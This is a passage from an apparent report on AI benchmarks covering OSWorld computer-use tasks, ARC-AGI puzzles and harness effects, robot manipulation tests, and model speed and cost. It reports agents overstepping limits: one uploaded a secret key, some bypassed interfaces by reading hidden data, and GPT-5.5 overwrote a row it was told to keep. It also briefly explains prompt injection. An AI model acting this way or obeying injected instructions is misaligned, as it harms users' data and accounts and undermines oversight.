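Epoch AI inspected every task in the benchmark and found that these scores depend on several things besides the ability to use a screen and mouse.

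| Share of tasks | What Epoch AI found |
|---|---|
| About 15% | An agent needs only a terminal, a window for typed commands |
| Another 30% | Commands and short programs can replace much of the clicking |
| About 10% | Serious errors make the task invalid |
| About 10% | The task depends on live websites, which can change |

In one task, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet with oversized cells, but the checking program would accept a zoom level too small to read. The instructions for another task specify rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checking program also requires the time to be noon on both days. Some instructions are so vague that Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about what they meant. A model can therefore fail by making a reasonable guess.

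The tasks have also changed over time. The benchmark's developers at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, revised most of the instructions in July 2025, when they published *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some of the later improvement in scores may therefore come from repaired tasks, though Epoch AI attributes much of it to better computer use. Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0 per cent supports this view because models in its category get no separate channel for running code, although an agent could presumably still open a terminal on the screen.

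The human baseline is modest too. Epoch AI suspects many of the students' slower tasks involved programs they had never used, such as the image editor GIMP. A score above 72 per cent therefore doesn't mean an agent is better than an office worker using familiar software.

Agents also seem to waste steps. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, whose OSWorld-Human dataset records how people solve the tasks. Most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries, and the median is six. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that agents take about 30 steps on average. Comparing this average with the median exaggerates the waste, because a few very long tasks raise the average. But every unnecessary step adds delay, since the model has to process another screenshot before it can act.

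### Longer office work

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and a guide to the company's rules. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. The agent can ask a simulated user questions.

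Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The main score counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The table shows the paper's best results for three models.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

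In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but with partial scoring. That is a gain of about 18 points over the comparable figure of 54.8 per cent. Comparing it with 20.6 per cent would make the gain look nearly three times as large. A partial score also doesn't show how many tasks a model finished. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed far fewer tasks in full. A company may reject an expense claim that has 26 of 27 details right, even though the claim would get 96 per cent in partial credit.

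By mid-2026, agents failed mostly because they lost instructions, overlooked messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or left results unchecked, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. Missed clicks were no longer the main obstacle. In a purchase-order task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old ones. Every model spent less than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

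Timing caused trouble even on simple pages. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving across the screen. The agent correctly located its close button, but the button had moved by the time the harness carried out the click. Partly for this reason, how long a task took people was an imperfect guide to how hard it was for agents. Of the tasks that people could finish within 30 minutes, only 11 per cent were easy for agents, and 44 per cent were hard. Those figures average the results of five models, so more tasks would probably have been easy for the best model.

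Some models avoid the on-screen interface where they can. GPT-5.5 devoted 78 per cent of its effort to code, files and direct connections to software. This approach uses its strengths but carries risks. In the purchase-order task, for example, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave unchanged.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Models' training data includes a great deal about spreadsheets and email. To test how well models solve problems that were not in that data, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that require almost no prior knowledge. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same form.

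Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people for *ARC-AGI-2*, paying each at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They kept a task in the benchmark only if at least two people had solved it. A typical person still can't solve every task. In the final set, people solved 66 per cent of the grids they attempted.

In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent at its medium setting, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5 per cent as noise. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0 per cent, according to OpenAI. ARC Prize thinks that practice explains some of the progress on these puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions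 of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. This may make the model excellent at this type of puzzle without making it equally good at unfamiliar problems in general.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score for each completed level is

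score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took, with a limit on the credit for beating people. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the test ends a level once a system has used five times the human number of actions.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch, 0.50 per cent. In games with five levels, a system would get that score by completing only the first level of each game and using about 3.7 times as many actions as people. So a score this low doesn't mean the model could do nothing, though it was clearly very far behind people.

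Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two people finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. momom2, a forum commenter, objects that this guarantees a high human score. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. But it can't explain the gap in March, because 0.50 per cent is also far below 48. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that people and models got the same information and that neither knew which test they were taking.

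### Whether the weakness was in the model or the harness

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these games. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and short notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, a summarising method that many agents use for long tasks.

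Two months later ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games in the table, which are harder than the public ones.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With saved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | No result |
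| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores differed in both model and harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and that gain must come from the model. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 62.7 per cent with the standard harness to 98.6 per cent with the second. Astra could therefore already play nearly all of the games, but the standard harness prevented it from using part of that ability.

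ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general system should manage with it. OpenAI argues for its own settings because it deploys its models with them and any customer can use them. OpenAI's settings are also closer to the human test on memory, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With those settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

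A harness can also raise a score by supplying the ability being tested. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another, probably because its designers had built in a strategy that suited only some games. Saving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and this method worked on games that OpenAI had not seen, so Astra's result is much better evidence of a general skill.

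A weakness in the harness offers little lasting protection against misuse, because anyone with access to the model can write better software around it, which takes far less time and money than training a new model. A regulator who judged Sol by its score of 13.3 per cent on the public games would have underestimated what the same model could do with two settings changed.

### What simulated environments leave out

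ARC-AGI-3 games pause while the model thinks, always respond to an action the same way, and have a definite goal. ARC Prize cites these limits as a reason not to treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Office simulations are closer to real work, but their designers also have to remove much of what makes the internet difficult.

In the original OSWorld, the check on a hotel search depended on the exact structure of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign could make the task impossible. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by running its own copies of 31 web services. This makes its scores easier to reproduce, but they don't measure how an agent copes when a familiar page looks different.

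The copies also lack the defences that real sites use against automated visitors. Most evaluations of the original OSWorld leave out its eight Google Drive tasks because of technical problems with Google accounts. A bank that asks for a passport and a video call would be a much greater obstacle, and skill at operating a computer wouldn't help an agent overcome it.

The web pages used to test agents also usually contain nothing meant to take control of the agent. Outside tests, an agent may face prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent may follow as if they came from its user. Toner said in October 2025 that such attacks were already holding back the wide use of agents. Criminals would have a strong reason to try them on an agent that handled money.

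Finally, researchers can reset a simulated computer after a mistake. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret key to another service. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for example by reading a program's hidden data. On a real website, the same behaviour could expose a customer's records or get the account blocked.

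## Spatial reasoning and robot manipulation

An agent that can use a computer can order parts and rent a workshop, but a person or robot still has to assemble the parts. Assembly takes spatial reasoning (judging where objects are and how they relate to each other) and the ability to manipulate objects with hands or a substitute. The AI systems of 2025 were much weaker at both than at exams or programming contests, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

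### Distances and layouts from video

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. A model might have to estimate the distance between a keyboard and a television, count the cabinets in a room or complete a route through it. Answers in numbers earn partial credit:

score = (number of tolerances met) / 10

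The ten tolerances run from 5 to 50 per cent in steps of five, and an answer meets a tolerance if its relative error is smaller. If two objects are 3 metres apart and the model answers 3.5, the error is about 17 per cent. The answer meets the seven tolerances from 20 to 50 per cent, so it scores 70 per cent.

People averaged 79 per cent on a sample of 400 questions, about 33 points more than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of 15 models. On questions about layout and the order in which objects appeared, people scored 94 to 100 per cent. The gap was much smaller for distances and sizes, which people also find hard to estimate.

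Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 of Gemini's wrong answers and traced about 71 per cent of the errors to spatial reasoning. Gemini usually recognised the objects and described the video accurately. In one case the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and Gemini concluded that someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right, when the correct answer was left. Asking the model to reason step by step, which helps a great deal in mathematics, did not help on average. Having it first draw a rough map of the room improved its answers about distance.

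Those scores are for 2024 models, but the weakness persisted through 2025. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), which combines nearly 20 datasets, found models competent at basic perception but consistently weak at spatial understanding and planning. Numerical estimation was among the weakest areas, so the smaller gap on distances in VSI-Bench may reflect people's difficulty more than the models' strength. In December, *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) still reported a substantial gap between models and people. Even models trained specially on spatial tasks did not carry the skill over to its questions.

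Reading an analogue clock is a smaller problem of the same kind. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in May 2025. They think models struggle with clocks probably because their training pictures show too few different times. They found that models were improving, but that the skill carried over only partly to different kinds of clock. More training pictures can fix a gap like this, but a system monitoring a factory through a camera would need to read every unfamiliar dial.

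### How a robot model turns pictures into movements

Many robot systems of 2025 relied on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one such model, built by the company Physical Intelligence. It works as follows:

1. The developers start with a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. It can tell a drying rack from a drawer before it has controlled any robot.
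2. People operate robots by remote control. Each recording links the camera images, the positions of the joints and the instruction to the movement the operator made next.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the operators' movements as high a probability as possible.
4. In use, the model first writes a sub-task, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers, body and wheels.
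5. Simple controllers move the robot towards these targets, of which there are 50 per second. The cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step divides the problem in two:

P(sub-task and movements) = P(sub-task, given the images and the task) × P(movements, given the images and the sub-task)

A robot can therefore fail by choosing the wrong sub-task or by carrying out the right one badly. At 50 targets per second, a ten-minute job involves 30,000 targets, whereas the desktop tasks in OSWorld typically took people about six actions.

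Robot data is scarce because it has to be collected deliberately. Developers can copy text from the internet that people wrote for their own purposes, but a record of how a gripper closes around a wet cup exists only if someone had a robot pick up the cup. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study by the Toyota Research Institute, large datasets often took months or years and several robots to collect. The institute trained its own models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. Recordings from one robot are also only partly usable for another, since their arms and cameras differ.

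Physical Intelligence partly got around this by mixing sources of training data. It had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. Versions trained without the data from other robots did significantly worse. Simulation is another cheap source of data, although a simulated cloth or hinge doesn't behave exactly like a real one.

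### What the companies demonstrated

Physical Intelligence ran its own tests of π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials per task. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but their score gives credit for partial completion, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would get about 50 per cent.

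Their experiment with different amounts of training data is more informative. In mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of locations in the mobile-robot data rose from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. Unfamiliar rooms were a much smaller obstacle once the training data was varied enough, at least for tidying. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind their own arms, and they sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

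Black and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4 chose the sub-tasks, and it did worse than any other version they tested. The robot model's own choices worked better than even a human expert's. GPT-4 was an old model by then, but the result suggests that general knowledge of kitchens is a poor substitute for knowing what a particular robot can do.

A model that only imitates its operators can at best be as good as they are. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, tried to get past that limit by having the company's next model learn from its own attempts. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second model learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until success. It then rates each action by its advantage:

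advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected afterwards

If the second model predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later predicts 70, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 70 = 20, meaning the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "positive" and the others "negative". The robot model trains on both, so it can learn from its failures. In use, it receives the label "positive" so that it reproduces the better behaviour.

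On varied laundry and espresso, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

| Job | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 90% or more |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 90% or more |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | About 90% |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Below 90% |

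The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A long run can still include many mistakes. At one drink every 200 seconds and a success rate of 90 per cent, the robot would make 234 drinks in 13 hours and get about 23 of them wrong.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and the robot maker Figure's Helix both use a language model to plan and a vision-language-action model to move (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, *Butter-Bench*, 2025). Helix's planner has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, which helps it respond quickly. An earlier Google report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes how Gemini 2.0 controlled robots without any training on robot movements, by writing code or following a few examples. Company demonstrations of robots folding clothes or unloading dishwashers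 are good evidence that a robot can do the job, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed in an unfamiliar home.

### Blind trials and a household competition

The Toyota Research Institute's study was much more careful, with 1,800 real-world trials in which testers compared models without knowing which one was controlling the robot. Each model attempted each real-world task 50 times under each condition. If a robot's true success rate is 50 per cent, ten attempts will typically give a result between about 20 and 80 per cent, while 50 attempts narrow the range to roughly 36 to 64 per cent.

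Researchers compared robot models trained on a single task with models first trained on over 500 tasks and then specialised in one. Under normal conditions in simulation, the broadly trained models were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the conditions, the broadly trained models were clearly better on 10 of the 16, although all models succeeded less often on most tasks. Broad training therefore seems to help most when conditions change unexpectedly.

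Without the second, specialised stage, the broadly trained model was on average no better than the single-task models, and under normal real-world conditions it was worse. A data-processing error that the team discovered after the tests may explain part of this. The absolute success rates are hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for rates around 50 per cent. Some failures were very basic. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, one of the specialised models never moved the robot from its starting position.

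*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let testers at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks instead of using a fixed set. All of them used the same type of robot arm. They ran two models one after the other from the same starting position, without knowing which was which, and said which did better. Combining 612 such comparisons gave a ranking of seven models. To check the ranking, the testers also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

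The ranking from the blind comparisons matched the full results much better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. A company could therefore test its robot honestly on a fixed set of tasks and still be misled about how it compares with others. A buyer can't tell from the ranking whether the best model is good enough to use, and Atreya and colleagues describe the performance of current models as limited. Three of the researchers, including Pertsch, had also worked on π0.5, and the strongest model in the group was based on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The blind design should have prevented most of the bias this might have caused.

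The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested longer jobs. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winners' paper, describes 50 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. The tasks lasted 6.6 minutes on average. A completed task scored 1, and an incomplete one scored the share of its goals the robot achieved.

In *Openpi Comet* (2025), the team that finished a very close second, building on π0.5, reports a score of 0.345 on its own validation runs. A robot could get that score by finishing about a third of the tasks and achieving nothing on the others, or by finishing none and achieving about a third of the goals in each. Either way, it would leave most of the housework undone, even though the robots had twice as long as the people who recorded the demonstrations. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks and cuts the time limit to 1.5 times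 the human duration, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), so its scores will not be directly comparable.

By October 2026, a general model in a suitable harness could compete with specialised robot models on some of the 2025 tasks. *RoboHarness* (2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with human-written instructions for each task. It scored 0.87 on picking up rubbish, compared with 0.67 and 0.77 for the top two entries of 2025, but only 0.40 on turning on a radio, compared with their 0.60 and 1.00. With five attempts per task, one success or failure changes a score by up to 0.2, so these results show only that the approach is promising.

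### What happens when the camera or the objects move

LIBERO is a popular simulated test in which a robot arm handles objects on a table or in a kitchen. By late 2025 several models scored above 95 per cent. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made controlled changes to the scenes and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
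|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Different camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Different starting position of the arm | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Different lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Lighting mattered much less for models with a second camera on the robot's wrist, which is so close to objects that shadows change little in its view. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three such models still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time. OpenVLA, which has only the main camera, almost stopped working when the lighting changed.

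The last row combines two changes that had very different effects. Adding objects to the table barely reduced several models' success, whereas moving the object to be picked up reduced it considerably. Results were even worse in a separate test that moved the objects slightly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90 per cent to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks.

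Fei and colleagues also removed the instructions, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without them. When they told it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it tended to reach for the soup anyway, and success on tasks changed in this way dropped almost to zero. The model had apparently learned which movement belonged to which scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90 per cent on the original test largely reflect memorised movements.

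*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, November 2026) supports this with an experiment that trained no robot model. The software searched recorded demonstrations for moments similar to what the robot was seeing and replayed the movements that had followed. It succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time on LIBERO, so a score in the nineties is possible with very little understanding of the task. Human workers also rely on habit, but they can usually adapt when someone moves an object.

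Later models handled the changes much better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 an overall score of 84.6 per cent on the changed scenes, compared with 71.4 for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8 per cent for a newer system. The newer system succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when the arm started in a different position, a change that had reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 37.2 per cent. It was still much weaker when the camera moved (60.9 per cent) or the objects did (58.4 per cent).

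Developers can fix some of these weaknesses with the right training data. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), moving the camera cut a model's success rate from 91.1 to 16.8 per cent. Training the model on the same scenes shown from other angles, and to choose consistent movements across them, raised its success rate with the moved camera to 87.2 per cent. This approach works well for changes that developers anticipate, but a real home also produces many unexpected ones.

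### Whether better planning would be enough

Sharrock and colleagues tested whether robots failed only because their movements were clumsy. If so, a frontier model could operate robots successfully as soon as the hardware and the movement models improved. To remove almost all of the difficult movements, they had language models deliver butter in an office using a small wheeled robot with simple commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo". Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand controlled the same robot with the same commands through a web page.

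| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
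| Complete delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

Each model had only 30 attempts, so the difference between Gemini's 12 successes and GPT-5's 9 could easily be chance, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large for that. Claude once turned back and forth to get a better view of the packages until it lost track of its position, and then gave up. Its 60 per cent for route planning also overstates its ability, since Sharrock and colleagues thought the robot had drifted around a corner by luck after repeated failures.

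Some mistakes were not spatial. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. During testing, a robot went over the edge of a staircase while trying to photograph it as a warning.

Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had trained specially for robots, scored 27 per cent. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training doesn't help with practical judgement. The evidence for that is thin, because the model succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may be the smaller of the two. The test does establish that better grippers alone would not have made the frontier models of 2025 into useful household robots.

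### Robots compared with human workers

Robots compare best with humans on endurance. Thirteen hours of making espresso is longer than a normal shift, and a robot needs no sleep. Speed is harder to judge, because Amin and colleagues compared their robot mainly with earlier versions of itself. But their limits of 200 seconds for a T-shirt and ten minutes for a box would be generous in a laundry or a warehouse, and most failures in the stages of the box task came from running out of time. In BEHAVIOR, the human demonstrators worked by remote control, so people using their own hands would presumably have been faster still.

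Robots are furthest behind humans in the variety of tasks they can do. Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each job, and two rounds of practice at assembling boxes took 1,920 attempts. A new employee would probably learn the job in an afternoon, and could also sweep the floor, answer a driver's question and notice that the labels had run out. Broad training is reducing the training each job requires. Toyota's researchers found that their broadly trained models needed fewer demonstrations to match a single-task model.

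Touch was still a problem for robots in 2026. A person screwing in a light bulb feels when the thread catches, but most vision-language-action models depend on cameras. *T-Rex* (2026) compared systems on 12 tasks that require delicate force, such as drawing a single playing card and screwing in a bulb. Models with extensive training but no sense of touch still failed at precise adjustments. Simply adding touch signals to π0.5 could make it worse, so robots seem to need training with touch as well as touch sensors.

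### Whether a system needs hands of its own

An AI system without hands could also affect the physical world by paying people to do the work, as managers and investors do when they have factories built. With money and an email account, it could hire electricians, couriers and laboratories that run experiments for a fee. It could use existing machines too. Robots have long been reliable at simple tasks in highly structured places such as production lines, where every part arrives in the same position and the weaknesses found in LIBERO hardly matter.

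Using people for physical tasks works best when the system can order a standard service from workers who already know how to do it. Directing unskilled people is harder, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests. A production line also needs people to install it, adapt it to a new product and repair it when it jams.

A model that hired people would still need spatial judgement, because an employer has to notice when a builder puts a wall in the wrong place. If it supervised through photographs and video, it would be relying on one of the weakest skills of 2025 models, and the workers would know more about the site than it did. It could hire an inspector, but it would then have to decide whom to believe if the inspector and the builder disagreed. Models may also have been weak at the personal side of such work, since none of them noticed in the butter test that the customer had left the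 room.

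## Speed, cost and parallel copies

A model that has to pay people for physical work can still do a lot of computer work itself, often within minutes and for less than a dollar. Its operator can also run thousands of copies. Reports of these advantages often mix up five quantities: how fast a model writes, how long it takes to finish a task, the price of a token, the cost of a successful result, and the number of copies running at once. A model can be hundreds of times better than people on one of these and barely better on another.

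### Fast writing and finished work

In the persuasion experiments of October 2025 to May 2026, models wrote more than 500 times as fast as the elite debaters. The speed gap is usually smaller for completing a whole task, because an agent may also reason at length, run programs, wait for web pages and correct its mistakes.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of finished work, comes from OpenAI. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks for AI models, and other experts compared the models' results with a professional's, all unlabelled. On the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, which costs $361 at median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about four and a half minutes and 76 cents per attempt.

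OpenAI rounded these results to "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*. In the same passage, OpenAI said the figures cover only the model's running time and the bill for using it, and exclude the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs.

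METR's agents were usually only several times faster than people. This lower figure doesn't mean that models have slowed down since GDPval, because METR's tasks are mostly programming work with many steps. Within GDPval, the better models did take longer. GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the professionals and GPT-5 was 90 times faster, presumably because GPT-5 reasons more before it answers.

### The cost of a successful result

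Checking a model's work can cost far more than running the model. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of one success is

cost per success = (a + c) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $1, half of all attempts succeed, and each needs half an hour of checking by someone who earns $100 an hour. A success then costs (1 + 50) / 0.5 = $102 on average. An expert who does the work in seven hours at the same wage costs $700. The model is about 7 times cheaper, or 700 times cheaper if we ignore checking and failed attempts.

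In this example, cutting the price of an attempt to 10 cents would save less than $2 per success. Raising the success rate to 90 per cent would lower the cost per success to $57. Even at $20 per attempt, a model that reliable would cost $78 per success, which is still less than the cheaper, less reliable model.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured values. An expert took 109 minutes on average to review a result, at a cost of $86. The model succeeded if the graders preferred its result to the professional's. In the last two columns of the table, the expert keeps trying the model until it succeeds.

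| Model | Success rate | Faster, model alone | Cheaper, model alone | Faster with review | Cheaper with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 5,172 times | 0.46 times | 0.53 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1,265 times | 1.06 times | 1.22 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 480 times | 1.28 times | 1.47 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 474 times | 1.39 times | 1.63 times |

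A value below 1 means the model made the work slower or more expensive. GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest model per attempt, but using it this way would have taken about twice the time and money of doing the work without it.

The last two columns probably underrate GPT-5. The review times come from graders who were comparing at least two results, and a manager would normally review a professional's work too. The standard for success is also strict. When other experts rated the losing results, only about 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If a customer would accept everything except the bad and catastrophic results, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82 per cent, and each success would cost about $105, 3.4 times cheaper than the professional.

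Two other simplifications favour the model. The calculation assumes that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first, but GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. About 3 per cent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing results were "catastrophic", or nearly 2 per cent of all its work. If each such mistake cost $10,000 and nobody caught it, the average damage would be about $180 per attempt, more than twice the price of the review that might have prevented it.

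Software that checks results can greatly change the cost calculation. The next table is based on the earlier $1 attempt, with a 50 per cent success rate and free checking software. The imperfect check passes every good result and one in ten bad ones.

| Who checks | Cost per success | Compared with $700 |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | $102 | 7 times cheaper |
| Imperfect software first, then a person checks what passed | $57 | 12 times cheaper |
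| Perfect software alone | $2 | 350 times cheaper |
| Imperfect software alone, with each missed mistake costing $1,000 | $102 | 7 times cheaper |

The last row costs as much as the first because 5 attempts in 100 produce a mistake that gets through, causing $100 of damage per success. If a mistake cost only $10, the imperfect software alone would be enough, at $3 per success.

Programming contests are close to the third row because software scores every entry. When Sakana AI's agent won one in December 2025, its 4,773 model calls cost about $1,000, or 21 cents each. If a person paid $100 an hour had spent half an hour checking each reply, the checking would have cost nearly $240,000.

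### Whether prices are falling

The list price of a token has changed little. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Those models also became much more capable, so a more useful measure is how fast the price of a given level of ability has fallen.

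Epoch AI has published the highest estimates of how fast AI costs have fallen. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that tokens from equally capable models fell more than tenfold in price between April 2023 and March 2025. A September 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This estimate also accounts for how many tokens a model uses, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For example, answering GPQA Diamond questions with 81 per cent accuracy cost 30 cents per question with o3 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

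Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score, but found that it fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Zhu's estimate of the rate of decline is much lower still.

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A given benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13 times cheaper each year |
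| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper each year |
| Zhu | Tokens from models of a given quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 times cheaper each year |
| Zhu | A completed task of a given quality | Part of the same period | No clear decline |

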